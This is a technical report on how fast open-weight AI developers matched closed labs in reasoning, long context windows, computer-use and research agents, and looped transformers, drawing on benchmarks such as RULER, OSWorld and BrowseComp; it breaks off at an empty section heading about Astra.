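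Anthropic may have had a reasoning model long before it released one. In a footnote, Epoch AI repeats word of mouth that Anthropic had its own version within about two weeks of o1's announcement, but it names no witness and doesn't indicate how good the version was. The timing is possible, since DeepSeek's final training runs for R1-Zero and R1 took under twelve days together, but only for a team that already had most of the parts ready. If the story is true, Anthropic waited about five months before releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and public release dates greatly overstate how long the secret lasted among the leading companies.

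Even a confirmed two-week lag would be measured only from o1's announcement. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before then, and OpenAI has not said when it first had a working version. The internal lead could be anything from a few months to well over a year.

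## Long context windows after Claude 100K and Gemini 1.5

A context window is the largest amount of text, counted in tokens, that a language model can take in at once. Developers advertise this figure, so rivals know exactly what they have to match, unlike with o1. An open-weight model came close to Claude's 100,000-token window six days before Anthropic announced it, and another matched Gemini 1.5's million-token window in the same month that Google announced it. Open-weight models took about another year to make good use of so much text.

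### Why long inputs are hard

For every token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another's key determines how much the other token's value contributes to the result. Each token is compared with all earlier ones, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. A million tokens need 100 times as many comparisons as 100,000. *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which describes Alibaba's million-token models, reports that attention can take over 90% of the computing time at a million tokens.

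Memory grows in proportion to length. While a model writes an answer, it keeps the keys and values of all past tokens in a store called the KV cache. Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter model has 48 layers, each with eight keys and eight values of 128 numbers per token:

2 × 48 × 8 × 128 = 98,304 numbers per token

At two bytes per number, a million tokens take up about 197 GB of memory, roughly seven times as much as the model's weights. An Nvidia A100 chip holds only 80 GB.

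The third difficulty is position. Attention alone takes no account of word order, so LLaMA and many other models use rotary position embedding (RoPE). It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates pair j of the token at position m by the angle

m · θⱼ, where θⱼ = 10000^(−2j/d)

Here d is the length of the query. The match between two rotated tokens depends on the distance between them, but a model learns to handle only the distances that occur in training. Meta had trained LLaMA on 2,048 tokens at a time. Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation* that it predicted longer texts about as badly as an untrained model.

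### Public methods for longer windows

Chen's team at Meta squeezed the new positions into the old range. If L is the original window and L′ the new one, position interpolation replaces position m with

m′ = m · L / L′

The method extends LLaMA's context window from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens by dividing every position by four, so positions 7,996 and 8,000 become 1,999 and 2,000. Distances between positions never exceed 2,048, but the model has to adapt to fractional positions such as 1,999.25.

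The rescaling needs only a little fine-tuning to work. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA could find a hidden five-digit number within only 2,560 tokens after 10,000 training steps, up from 2,048. With it, the model could do so within 32,768 tokens after 200 steps. The test was lenient, since a 20% success rate counted as a pass. The 32,768-token version also got worse at short tasks, and its score on BoolQ, a reading test, fell from 76.1% to 64.7%.

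Squeezing all positions equally blurs the order of neighbouring words. RoPE's fastest pair turns by 57 degrees from one token to the next, but by less than two degrees after a 32-fold extension. *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) therefore leaves the fastest pairs unchanged, fully rescales the slowest and partly rescales those in between. It also sharpens the attention weights slightly. Fine-tuning with this method extended Llama 2's window from about 4,000 to 128,000 tokens in 600 steps, using less than 0.1% as much text as the original pretraining.

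Much of this work was public from the start. A hobbyist called kaiokendev published position interpolation in a blog post at about the same time as Meta, and parts of YaRN first appeared in forum posts. Meta's Code Llama and an early Qwen model used versions of these ideas before the YaRN paper came out. *Thus Spake Long-Context Large Language Model* (2025), a survey, lists Llama 3.1 among the later models that adopted YaRN.

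Neither method solves the memory problem in training. Liu, Zaharia and Abbeel (2023), in *Ring Attention with Blockwise Transformers for Near-Infinite Context*, split the sequence across chips arranged in a ring. Each chip keeps the queries for its own block of tokens. While it compares them with one block of keys and values, it passes that block to the next chip and receives another from the previous one. After a full round, all queries have met all keys, and the result is exact. The transfers add no time if the calculation takes at least as long. For blocks of c tokens, chips that perform F operations per second and connections that carry B bytes per second, this means

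4dc² / F ≥ 4dc / B, and therefore c ≥ F / B

Each second, an A100 performs 312 trillion operations and its fastest connection carries 300 billion bytes, so a block needs at least 1,040 tokens. With 32 of these chips, the team could train a 7-billion-parameter model on sequences of up to about 4 million tokens, up from 128,000. The chips still have to make all the comparisons, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the sequence length.

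### Advertised lengths

Anthropic's *Introducing 100K Context Windows* (2023) announced on 11 May 2023 that Claude's context window had grown from 9,000 to 100,000 tokens. MosaicML's *MPT-7B-StoryWriter-65k+* (2023) describes an open-weight model for writing fiction and dates it to 5 May. MosaicML, an American start-up, had fine-tuned the model on 65,000-token passages, and it could write stories of up to 84,000 tokens on a single server. MosaicML used a public position method called ALiBi and can't have copied anything from Anthropic's announcement, which came six days later.

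| Date | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Claude: 100,000 | MPT-7B-StoryWriter: 65,000 |
| September 2023 | | Llama 2 with YaRN: 128,000 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo: 128,000; Claude 2.1: 200,000 | |
| February 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 1 million, in preview | Large World Model: 1 million |
| By April 2024 | | Yi-34B-200K: 200,000 |
| July 2024 | | Llama 3.1: 128,000 |
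| January 2025 | | Qwen2.5-1M: 1 million; MiniMax-01: 4 million |
| April to July 2026 | | DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3: 1 million |

Open-weight models passed Claude's 100,000-token window within four months, and OpenAI did so in about six. Willison (2023), in *22nd November 2023*, notes that GPT-4 Turbo had overtaken Claude before Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 2.1* (2023) announced a 200,000-token window. Google's Gemini had a 32,000-token window until February 2024.

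Google then moved far ahead of the other closed developers. *Our next-generation model* (Pichai and Hassabis) announced Gemini 1.5 Pro with a standard window of 128,000 tokens and a window of one million for a limited group of customers. It disclosed that the model was a mixture-of-experts model but not how Google had extended the window. *What is a long context window?* (Gartenberg, 2024) reports that the team had originally aimed for 128,000 tokens and had since tested 10 million internally. In May, *Gemini 1.5 Pro updates, 1.5 Flash debut and 2 new Gemma models* (Velloso and Woodward, 2024) invited developers to sign up for a window of 2 million.

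Liu, Yan and colleagues (2024), academics at Berkeley, describe Large World Model in *World Model on Million-Length Video And Language With Blockwise RingAttention*. They used ring attention and a rescaled RoPE to extend Llama 2 7B's context window in five stages, the first reaching 32,000 tokens and the last a million. They call Gemini 1.5 concurrent work, so their model is not a reproduction of it, but it does show that public methods were enough to reach the same context length.

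OpenAI and Anthropic were slower than some open-weight developers. *MiniMax-01* (2025) describes the model's 4-million-token window as 20 to 32 times as long as those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so their windows were roughly 125,000 to 200,000 tokens eleven months after Gemini 1.5. Anthropic later lengthened Claude's window. TechCrunch's report on the increase, *Anthropic’s Claude AI model can now handle longer prompts*, mentions Llama 4 Scout's advertised 10-million-token window, so the increase came at least 14 months after Gemini 1.5.

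### Usable lengths

Developers often support an advertised context length with a needle-in-a-haystack test, in which the model has to find one planted fact in a long text. Gemini 1.5 Pro found it 99% of the time in texts of up to a million tokens, and Large World Model did almost as well. But the test is easy, and when Large World Model's Berkeley developers planted two facts in a million tokens and asked for both, the model scored 67%.

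Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RULER*, built a harder test with 13 tasks, such as finding several facts among decoys, following chains of variables and picking out the most frequent words. They counted a length as usable if the model scored at least as well as Llama 2 7B does on 4,000 tokens, which is 85.6%. Their results appear below together with Alibaba's for one of its own models:

| Model | Advertised length | Score at 4,000 | Score at 32,000 | Score at 128,000 | Usable length |
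|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (closed) | 1 million | 96.7 | 95.9 | 94.4 | over 128,000 |
| GPT-4 (closed) | 128,000 | 96.6 | 93.2 | 81.2 | 64,000 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 128,000 | 96.5 | 94.8 | 66.6 | 64,000 |
| Yi-34B-200K | 200,000 | 93.3 | 87.5 | 77.3 | 32,000 |
| GLM4 9B | 1 million | 94.7 | 89.9 | 83.1 | 64,000 |
| Large World Model 7B | 1 million | 82.3 | 69.1 | 65.0 | under 4,000 |
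| Qwen2.5-14B-1M | 1 million | 97.5 | 94.9 | 92.2 | at least 128,000 |

Large World Model had the same advertised context length as Gemini but scored 29 points lower at 128,000 tokens. Yi-34B-200K found single facts almost perfectly, but in one word-counting task at 128,000 tokens, more than 80% of its output was copied from the worked example in the prompt. GPT-4 also fell short of its advertised length, so closed developers exaggerated too.

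In January 2025, eleven months after Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2.5-14B-1M scored within about two points of it on the RULER benchmark. RULER's standard version stops at 128,000 tokens, so this result doesn't show that the two models were equal at a million tokens. MiniMax reports that its model, released the same month, did significantly better on RULER than leading commercial and open models on inputs longer than 200,000 tokens. On this evidence, open-weight developers matched Gemini's advertised million-token window immediately and its performance in about eleven months.

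RULER's texts are artificial, and Hsieh and colleagues warn that they had not verified how well the scores predict performance on realistic tasks. Alibaba's January 2025 report also includes results on LV-Eval, whose questions require combining many scattered pieces of evidence. Yang and colleagues changed its scoring rules to accept more correct answers. At 16,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-14B-1M scored 54.5 and the closed GPT-4o mini scored 52.9. At 128,000 tokens, they scored 47.6 and 40.7, while Llama 3.1 70B scored 26.2. GPT-4o mini was OpenAI's cheap model, so the comparison is only weak evidence about the best closed models of the time.

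By 2026 large open-weight models commonly offered a million tokens of context. DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April (Willison, *DeepSeek V4*, 2026), and DeepInfra's *Kimi K3 vs DeepSeek V4 Pro vs GLM-5.2* (2026) lists two more Chinese models that had followed by July. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the model did better than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on academic long-context tests but was three to six months behind the best closed models in reasoning, so long context was no longer where it trailed most.

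### What held the open models back

Rivals' delay in matching Gemini 1.5's context window had little to do with missing methods. Position interpolation, YaRN and ring attention were all public by October 2023. Google may have had better methods, but its rivals did not need them to reach a million tokens.

Alibaba's experiments give the clearest view of what else was missing. The table shows RULER scores at 128,000 tokens for three sizes of Qwen2.5:

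| How Alibaba prepared the model | 7B | 14B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on up to 32,000 tokens | 31.4 | 53.0 | 67.0 |
| The same model, with positions remapped when it runs | 55.1 | 78.1 | 88.4 |
| Further training on up to 262,144 tokens | 84.4 | 92.2 | not released |

The remapping combines YaRN's sharper attention with a public method that keeps every distance between tokens within the trained range. It added 21 to 25 points without any training. Long-context training then added 29 points for the smallest model and 14 for the next size up. The largest model reached 88.4 without long-context training, so a strong base model can replace part of that training.

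Training on longer texts alone may not be enough. Yang and colleagues explain that a model can usually predict the next word of a natural text from the words just before it, so it learns little about distant connections. They added artificial tasks, such as reordering shuffled paragraphs and retrieving a passage by keyword. The Berkeley team had earlier addressed the same problem by having a model write questions about parts of books. Hsieh and colleagues found that the million-token version of Large World Model did worse at 256,000 tokens than the version trained on 512,000, probably because it had too little training to adapt to its new position settings.

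This is fairly firm evidence that long training, and the data for it, limited usable context length up to 128,000 tokens. But Alibaba changed the data, the training length and the position settings together, so its results can't separate their effects. The evidence is also weaker at a million tokens, where Alibaba mainly tested retrieval of hidden facts.

At a million tokens, memory and serving cost probably mattered more. Google limited its first million-token window to a preview, and Gartenberg writes that the window was computationally intensive and needed work to reduce waiting times. Alibaba first tried to save computation by skipping less important comparisons, but this reduced its 7-billion-parameter model's retrieval accuracy to 60% or lower beyond 400,000 tokens. After Alibaba adjusted the method, the model recovered most of its accuracy and still processed long inputs about four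 times faster.

Two Chinese developers changed attention itself. MiniMax chose its model's size so that one server with eight chips could process over a million tokens. In seven of every eight layers it used linear attention, which leaves out the softmax step and can therefore change the order of multiplication:

(Q · Kᵀ) · V = Q · (Kᵀ · V)

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values. The left side builds a table of all pairs of tokens, while the right side first combines the keys and values into a small table whose size doesn't depend on the length of the text. For a million tokens and queries of 128 numbers each, this reduces the work in those layers by a factor of nearly 8,000. *MiniMax-01* calls its model the first successful use of linear attention on this scale. DeepSeek instead compressed the stored keys and values, known as the KV cache. At a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of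 the computation per new token and 10% of the KV cache that its predecessor V3.2 would need. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains that this helps agents, whose long records of earlier steps can fill a chip's memory and stop the work.

The slow response of OpenAI and Anthropic also suggests that the obstacle was serving cost. Both had strong base models and plenty of engineers, and a small academic team had already published a working million-token model, so a Google secret probably does not explain their delay of eleven months or more. They may also have seen little demand for such long inputs. Developers seldom publish what a million-token request costs them, so the evidence that serving cost was the obstacle comes from this delay and from MiniMax's and DeepSeek's efforts to reduce that cost.

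## Computer use and agent training after the closed releases of 2024

In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer by looking at the screen, moving the mouse and typing. On 23 January 2025 OpenAI launched Operator, which used a web browser in the same way, and ten days later it launched Deep Research, which searched the web and wrote reports. Neither company released its training data or the simulated computers and websites its models had practised on. An open-weight model matched Claude's first computer-use score within three months. Matching Operator took about six months and matching Deep Research about nine, compared with the 130 days between o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1.

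### What an agent learns

A computer-use agent works in a loop. At each step the model receives the task, its earlier actions and the latest screenshots, writes some reasoning, and outputs an action such as click(x, y) or write(text). Software carries out the action and takes a new screenshot. The loop ends when the model outputs a terminate action or runs out of steps. Training adjusts the weights to improve

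P( aₜ | I, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₜ )

where I is the instruction, s is the state of the screen and a is an action. The record of a whole attempt is called a trajectory. Agents that call tools work in the same way, with search results or the output of a command in place of screenshots.

Long tasks are difficult because each step adds another chance of error. An agent that gets 98% of its steps right and can never recover from a mistake will finish 67% of 20-step tasks but only 0.2% of 300-step tasks. Developers therefore try to teach recovery as well as accuracy, using demonstrations and reinforcement learning on simulated computers.

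### Why the practice material is hard to copy

A developer who wanted to follow DeepSeek-R1 could take the algorithm from a paper and collect mathematics problems with known answers from the web. The web has much less training material for computer use. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, wrote in its *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) that public recordings of computer use soon ran out and that most showed what people did but not why. The company installed a recording tool on annotators' own computers and asked them to think aloud as they worked.

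Reinforcement learning also needs computers that software can reset after each attempt, a large set of tasks, and a way to check each result. ByteDance ran several thousand virtual machines and wrote tasks for 690 websites. Developers who read a paper describing this setup would still need their own machines and tasks. ByteDance also regularly replaced the tasks and the model that its annotators corrected, so that new data would address the newest model's weaknesses. Stolen trajectories would therefore probably lose some of their value over time.

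The algorithm was the easy part to obtain. ByteDance used PPO, which did better than GRPO in the company's early tests, and took the higher clipping limit from the public DAPO paper. Software for running many practice machines at once is now public too, for example from the open-source project trycua.

### How OpenCUA learned from demonstrations

*OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) describes the demonstration stage in unusual detail. The team, from the University of Hong Kong, Moonshot AI and other institutions, built a program that records the screen, mouse and keyboard while people do ordinary tasks. In six months, 634 part-time annotators produced most of a dataset of 22,625 tasks, averaging 18.6 steps each.

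The team's software merged the thousands of tiny mouse movements and key presses in a raw recording into clicks, drags and typed text. It then paired each action with the screenshot from just before it. For clicks, the software used a frame from before the mouse began to move, because at the moment of a click the pointer is already on the right button and would reveal where to click.

Training on these pairs alone produced a model that completed only 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, the main benchmark for computer use. The team then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet compare the screenshots before and after each step, flag mistakes, and write the observations and plans that could have led to each correct action. The model was not trained on the mistaken steps, but the reasoning at later steps could refer back to them, so it learned to notice and correct errors. With this added text, a model trained on about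 27,000 trajectories reached 18.5%.

OpenCUA-32B started from an open-weight Qwen model that can read images. Its first training stage used 35 billion tokens of general text, images and grounding exercises, in which the model finds the button or field that an instruction refers to. The second stage used 60 billion tokens and concentrated on the recorded tasks. A later 72-billion-parameter version was also trained on 8,000 attempts by OpenAI's o3, working with a separate grounding model. That version scored 45.0%, up from 5.0% for the Qwen model it started from. The team used no reinforcement learning.

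The dataset cost about $32,000, including the reasoning text. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter and token, training the 72-billion-parameter model needed about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, or roughly 250,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip at 40% of its peak speed. Even at $1 an hour, the compute would have cost several times as much as the data. At this scale, the six months of collection and the work of designing the process were a bigger obstacle than the money.

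The team trained OpenCUA-32B on 41,428 trajectories. Moonshot had recorded nearly 24,000 of these on Ubuntu but released only about 5,000 of its Ubuntu recordings. Ubuntu recordings helped more on OSWorld than Windows and macOS recordings did, so outsiders received the whole method but lacked much of the data most useful for reproducing the result.

### How UI-TARS-2 used reinforcement learning

ByteDance trains UI-TARS-2 in repeated cycles. It first continues pretraining on tutorials and recordings, then fine-tunes the model on good trajectories, and finally applies reinforcement learning. For some of the fine-tuning data, the current model proposes each action on a live machine and an annotator accepts or replaces it. The newly trained model then attempts more tasks, and ByteDance uses the good attempts for the next round of fine-tuning and the poor ones for continued pretraining.

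The reward depends on the task. In games, a script reads the score. For questions that require web research, a language model compares the agent's answer with the known one. Many website tasks have no known answer, so UI-TARS-2 judges its own attempts from the text record and the last five screenshots. On 300 attempts labelled by people, this judge had an F1 score, which reflects both missed successes and false alarms, of 83.8. It marked too many failed attempts as successes, but the agent still improved. ByteDance suggests that even failed attempts contain many correct steps worth rewarding.

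Reinforcement learning raised the OSWorld score from 43.0% to 47.5%, although most of the practice tasks were in a browser. This gain, which is smaller than R1-Zero's in mathematics, reflects only part of what the method contributed, because the fine-tuned model had already learned from successful attempts by earlier versions trained with reinforcement learning.

### OSWorld scores from 2024 to 2026

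OSWorld has 369 tasks in real desktop software, and scripts check the final result. According to XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* page, OSWorld-Verified corrected faulty tasks on 28 July 2025, and OSWorld 2.0 replaced the tasks with much longer ones on 26 June 2026. Scores also depend on the number of steps allowed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps and 62.9% with 100, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results. Most of the Verified scores in the table come from that leaderboard. The figures for Operator, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and MiMo come from Steel.dev, which collects agent benchmark results, including some that developers report themselves.

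| Released | Model | Weights | Version | Step limit | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | closed | original | 50 | 22.0 |
| January 2025 | UI-TARS 72B | open | original | 50 | 24.6 |
| January 2025 | Operator | closed | original | 50 | 32.6 |
| July 2025 | OpenCUA-32B | open | Verified | 50 | 34.1 |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | closed | Verified | 100 | 62.9 |
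| October 2025 | OpenCUA-72B | open | Verified | 100 | 45.0 |
| January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | open | Verified | 100 | 63.3 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | closed | Verified | not stated | 72.7 |
| April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | open | Verified | 100 | 73.1 |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | Verified | 100 | 83.4 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | closed | Verified | 100 | 86.0 |
| September 2026 | MiMo-V2.6-Pro (Xiaomi) | open | Verified | not stated | 82.0 |

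ByteDance published the first UI-TARS two days before Operator came out, so UI-TARS can't have copied Operator. OpenCUA was probably under way by then too, since its six months of recording would otherwise have taken up all the time between Operator's release and its own. OpenCUA-32B's 34.1% is directly comparable with the 31.3% that Operator's model scored on the corrected tasks with the same step limit.

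A company can also match a rival well before it releases the model to outsiders. In April 2025, ByteDance reported 42.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, above the 38.1% that OpenAI had announced for Operator, which was allowed more steps. The downloadable version of UI-TARS-1.5 had only 7 billion parameters and scored 27.4% on OSWorld-Verified.

By August 2026 the best models had reached about 86% on OSWorld-Verified, so the benchmark no longer separated them well. OSWorld 2.0 does. Epoch AI describes 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, each with about 27 checkpoints. An agent's partial score is the share of checkpoints it passes. In tests by the benchmark's developers, which Steel.dev also lists, three Chinese models that had matched Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the older tasks fell far behind it:

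| Model | OSWorld-Verified (%) | OSWorld 2.0, partial (%) | OSWorld 2.0, fully completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1 | 41.5 | 8.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 73.1 | 22.1 | 4.6 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 73.3 | 21.5 | 2.8 |
| MiniMax M3 | 75.2 | 22.3 | 4.6 |

All four models had 500 steps and the same kind of tool access on the new tasks. Their developers may have trained them heavily on tasks like those in the old benchmark, or the models may lose track during long tasks. In either case, the older scores made the followers look closer than they were.

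The gap narrowed quickly. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has a partial score of 58.3% on Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), above the 54.8% for Claude Opus 4.8 from May. OSWorld 2.0 had been public for only three weeks when K3 launched, which left little time to train for it. Closed models have since moved ahead. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic reports 77.9% for Claude Fable 5.1. These figures are not strictly comparable with K3's, because OpenAI used only the tasks that run offline and Anthropic changed some tasks and their grading.

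### Wrappers and trained agents

Some of the fastest imitations of closed agents were wrappers, which required no training. A wrapper is a program that sends screenshots or search results to someone else's model and carries out its replies. It may also plan the work, keep notes or check results. In July 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 23.0% on OSWorld-Verified by itself and 56.0% inside Agent S2.5, a wrapper from the start-up Simular. Simular had built a much better agent, but it still depended on OpenAI's model and had learned nothing about how to train one.

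Developers' own scores also reflect this kind of software. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 72.1% to 78.5% when Anthropic improved the zoom tool and changed the limit on the length of each turn.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba measured the effect more systematically in *OpenGCUA*. They let eight existing models write short programs that combine mouse clicks with direct commands, and choose when to look at the screen. On OSWorld 2.0's offline tasks, this raised the average score by 19.6 points and cut the gap between the strongest and weakest models by more than half. Outsiders can rebuild this part of a closed agent quickly, especially since OpenAI's public guide recommends letting the model write code.

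Some differences remained when both models used the same wrapper. In four tasks on a real Mac, Qwen3.8-Max used 19.4 times as many reasoning tokens as GPT-6 Astra and completed fewer tasks. Four tasks are too few for a reliable ratio, but the result fits the idea that much of the remaining lead comes from training. Zhou and colleagues had not yet released a trained model of their own.

### Copies of Deep Research

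OpenAI said it had trained Deep Research with reinforcement learning on difficult browsing tasks. Within two days Hugging Face had an open version, which was a wrapper around OpenAI's o1. It scored about 55% on GAIA, a test for general assistants, against 67% for the original.

Trained versions took longer to appear. In March 2025, Search-R1, an academic project led from the University of Illinois, used reinforcement learning to teach small Qwen and Llama models to search while they reasoned. The model could write a search query at any point, and the software inserted the results into its text. The project excluded the inserted text from training because the model had not written it, and rewarded only correct final answers. The model searched a stored copy of Wikipedia, so the practice environment cost very little. But the questions were far easier than a typical request to Deep Research.

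For Kimi K2, released in July 2025, Moonshot used another cheap substitute for real tool use. It collected more than 3,000 real tools, generated over 20,000 artificial ones, and had language models play the users and simulate the tools' outputs. Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch followed in September, trained largely on software-generated questions. It scored 43.4% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, compared with 51.5% for OpenAI's Deep Research. Kimi K2 Thinking surpassed both in November with 60.2%.

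By July 2026, open-weight models had caught up on this test. Moonshot AI reported 91.2% for Kimi K3, while OpenAI had published 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic 88.0% for Claude Fable 5. On OSWorld 2.0, K3 trailed the same two models by about 4 and 8 points. Training for web research requires only a search tool and questions with known answers, whereas training for long desktop tasks requires working software and many separate checks. The difference between the two results is what one would expect if the need to build practice environments slows followers down, but two benchmarks are weak evidence.

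### Did agent skills spread more slowly than reasoning?

| Closed release | First open-weight model to match it | Test | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | AIME | 130 |
| Claude computer use, October 2024 | UI-TARS 72B | OSWorld | 91 |
| Operator, January 2025 | OpenCUA-32B | OSWorld-Verified | 186 |
| Deep Research, February 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | BrowseComp | 277 |
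| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | OSWorld-Verified | 120 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Kimi K3 | OSWorld 2.0 | 49 |

The first generation of trained agents spread to rival developers more slowly than reasoning did, except for Claude's early and rather weak version. From late 2025 the lags were about as short as for reasoning, or shorter. By then large developers such as Moonshot were training their main models as agents from the start, while OpenCUA had to add computer use to a Qwen model that could barely do it.

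These lags measure capability and are little evidence of whether the followers used the same methods. OpenCUA relied on text written by Claude, and its larger version also imitated o3. A company that sells an agent has to let customers watch it work, and others can use any recorded session as a training demonstration. Zhou and colleagues have published the trajectories of all eight models they tested, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. A follower that trains on these trajectories can reproduce some of the agents' behavior without building the environments where they learned it, but would still need its own environments for reinforcement learning.

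## Techniques that moved from public research into closed labs

Closed developers also use public research, though they seldom say which published methods they use. The most recent example is recurrent depth, which runs the same layers of a network several times. Researchers at Google and DeepMind published the idea in 2018, and in September 2026 a news report said that OpenAI's flagship model used it. Three other companies released recurrent-depth models within the next twelve weeks. They may have been copying OpenAI, but all of them could have read the published research.

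### Public ideas in OpenAI's open-weight models

OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, are the strongest evidence that closed labs use published techniques, because anyone can download the models and inspect their design. These mixture-of-experts models use rotary position embedding, which Jianlin Su and colleagues at the Chinese company Zhuiyi Technology published in 2021. OpenAI extended the context window to 131,072 tokens with YaRN, another public method.

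The models also use grouped-query attention, which Google researchers published in May 2023. An attention layer has many heads, which compare tokens in parallel. In the original design, each head has its own queries, keys and values, but grouped-query attention lets several heads share one set of keys and values. The larger gpt-oss model has 64 query heads but eight sets of keys and values in each layer, so its KV cache needs an eighth of the memory that 64 sets would.

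FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues at Stanford published in 2022, saves memory by never storing the full table that compares every token with every other. For a text of 131,072 tokens, that table has 17 billion entries per attention head, or 34 GB at two bytes each. FlashAttention computes it in blocks small enough for the chip's fastest memory and keeps only running totals. The result is the same as for ordinary attention, so no one can tell from the weights whether a developer used it. The evidence that OpenAI did is its own statement in the gpt-oss model card.

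The evidence that closed labs use Muon is weaker. Keller Jordan and collaborators developed this optimiser in public in late 2024. It evens out each update to a weight matrix, so that a few dominant directions don't account for most of the change. Moonshot disclosed that it trained Kimi K2 with a version of Muon. Jordan later joined OpenAI, which suggests that the company was interested in such work but doesn't prove that it trains its models with Muon.

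The gpt-oss models don't show when OpenAI adopted any of these methods or whether its closed models use them. But OpenAI probably didn't learn four outside methods just for two models it released openly.

### How a looped transformer works

In an ordinary transformer, each token passes through every layer once. In a looped transformer, which is another name for recurrent depth, the output of a block of layers goes back into the same block for another pass with the same weights. Raschka explains this with Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open-weight model whose 22 layers all run twice. The table compares it with two ordinary designs, leaving out the layers that convert tokens to numbers and back:

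| Design | Layers stored | Layers run per token | Memory for weights | Computation | KV cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 layers, run once | 22 | 22 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 22 layers, run twice | 22 | 44 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 44 different layers | 44 | 44 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Looping reduces the memory needed for weights but not the computation. It doesn't reduce the KV cache either, because the second pass produces different keys and values from the first.

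For a long time, the extra passes did not seem to be a better use of computation than an ordinary model. *Loop the Loopies!*, a July 2026 paper by Gao, Chen and colleagues, notes that with N times the compute, a model with N times the parameters usually beats one that loops N times. *SMELT* (2026), from Tsinghua University and ByteDance, cites an earlier estimate that r passes through one block are worth about as much as r^0.46 different blocks. By that estimate, two passes are worth about 1.38 blocks and four are worth about 1.89, although they use as much computation as two and four blocks.

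Raschka describes experiments in which looping hardly changed how much a model could memorise but improved its performance on multi-step mathematics. This makes sense, since facts have to be stored in parameters, while a long calculation needs many sequential steps.

### Public research since 2018

Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018) introduced the earliest version for transformers in *Universal Transformers*. Their model applied one layer repeatedly and could stop early on easy words. On a set of 20 simple reading tasks, its average error was 0.29%, compared with 22.1% for an ordinary transformer. It also used more passes for harder questions, averaging 3.8 per word when the answer depended on three facts in the story and 2.3 when it depended on one.

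In February 2025, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, scaled the idea up to a language model with 3.5 billion parameters, called Huginn. It has three parts:

e = P(x), sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), p = C(sᵣ)

P has two layers that convert the text x into e. R is a block of four layers that runs r times, starting from random numbers s₀ and updating the state s on each pass. It also receives e on every pass, which keeps the process stable. C has two layers that turn the final state into probabilities p for the next token.

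With 32 passes through the looped block, the model's eight stored layers become equivalent to 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. The looped block has about 1.5 billion parameters, as do the parts that run once, so the computation resembles that of an ordinary model with 1.5 + 32 × 1.5 ≈ 50 billion parameters. Geiping's team varied the number of passes at random during training, which lets users choose more passes for harder problems. Raschka notes that scores on a common-sense test levelled off after about eight passes, while mathematics and programming benefited from more. The team released the model, code and data.

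ByteDance followed in October 2025 with Ouro, whose 2.6-billion-parameter version runs all 48 layers four times. By the summer of 2026, several more Chinese groups were working on looping. The start-up FaceMind submitted a paper on looped models for simulating physical scenes on 16 June, according to Sina's *Loop大爆发！中国团队打响AI架构翻身仗* (2026). Nanbeige4.2-3B, trained from scratch on 28 trillion tokens, came out in July. That month, Gao and colleagues released Loopie, a looped mixture-of-experts model with 20 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active.

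*SMELT*, dated 10 August but released in September, gave the fairest test of whether looping is worth its cost. The team compared looped and ordinary models with nearly the same computation per token, total parameters and KV cache. In one example, the ordinary model had 12 layers with a width of 1,280, the number of values that represent each token. The looped one ran its middle six layers twice, which made 18 layer runs. Computation per layer grows roughly with the square of the width, so the team narrowed the looped model to 1,056:

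12 × 1,280² ≈ 19.7 million

18 × 1,056² ≈ 20.1 million

Narrower layers hold fewer parameters, so the team made up the difference by raising the number of experts in each layer from 192 to 288.

In models with up to 54 billion parameters (not counting embeddings), looping reached the same loss with 6.8 to 18.0% less training compute. That is a compute multiplier of 1.07 to 1.22, far below the roughly 2.5 that DeepSeek reported for its early mixture-of-experts model. Benchmark scores improved more than expected from the loss alone. Other developers did not have these results before September, but by then they could already work from Huginn's code and Gao and colleagues' paper on Loopie.

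### What is known about Astra

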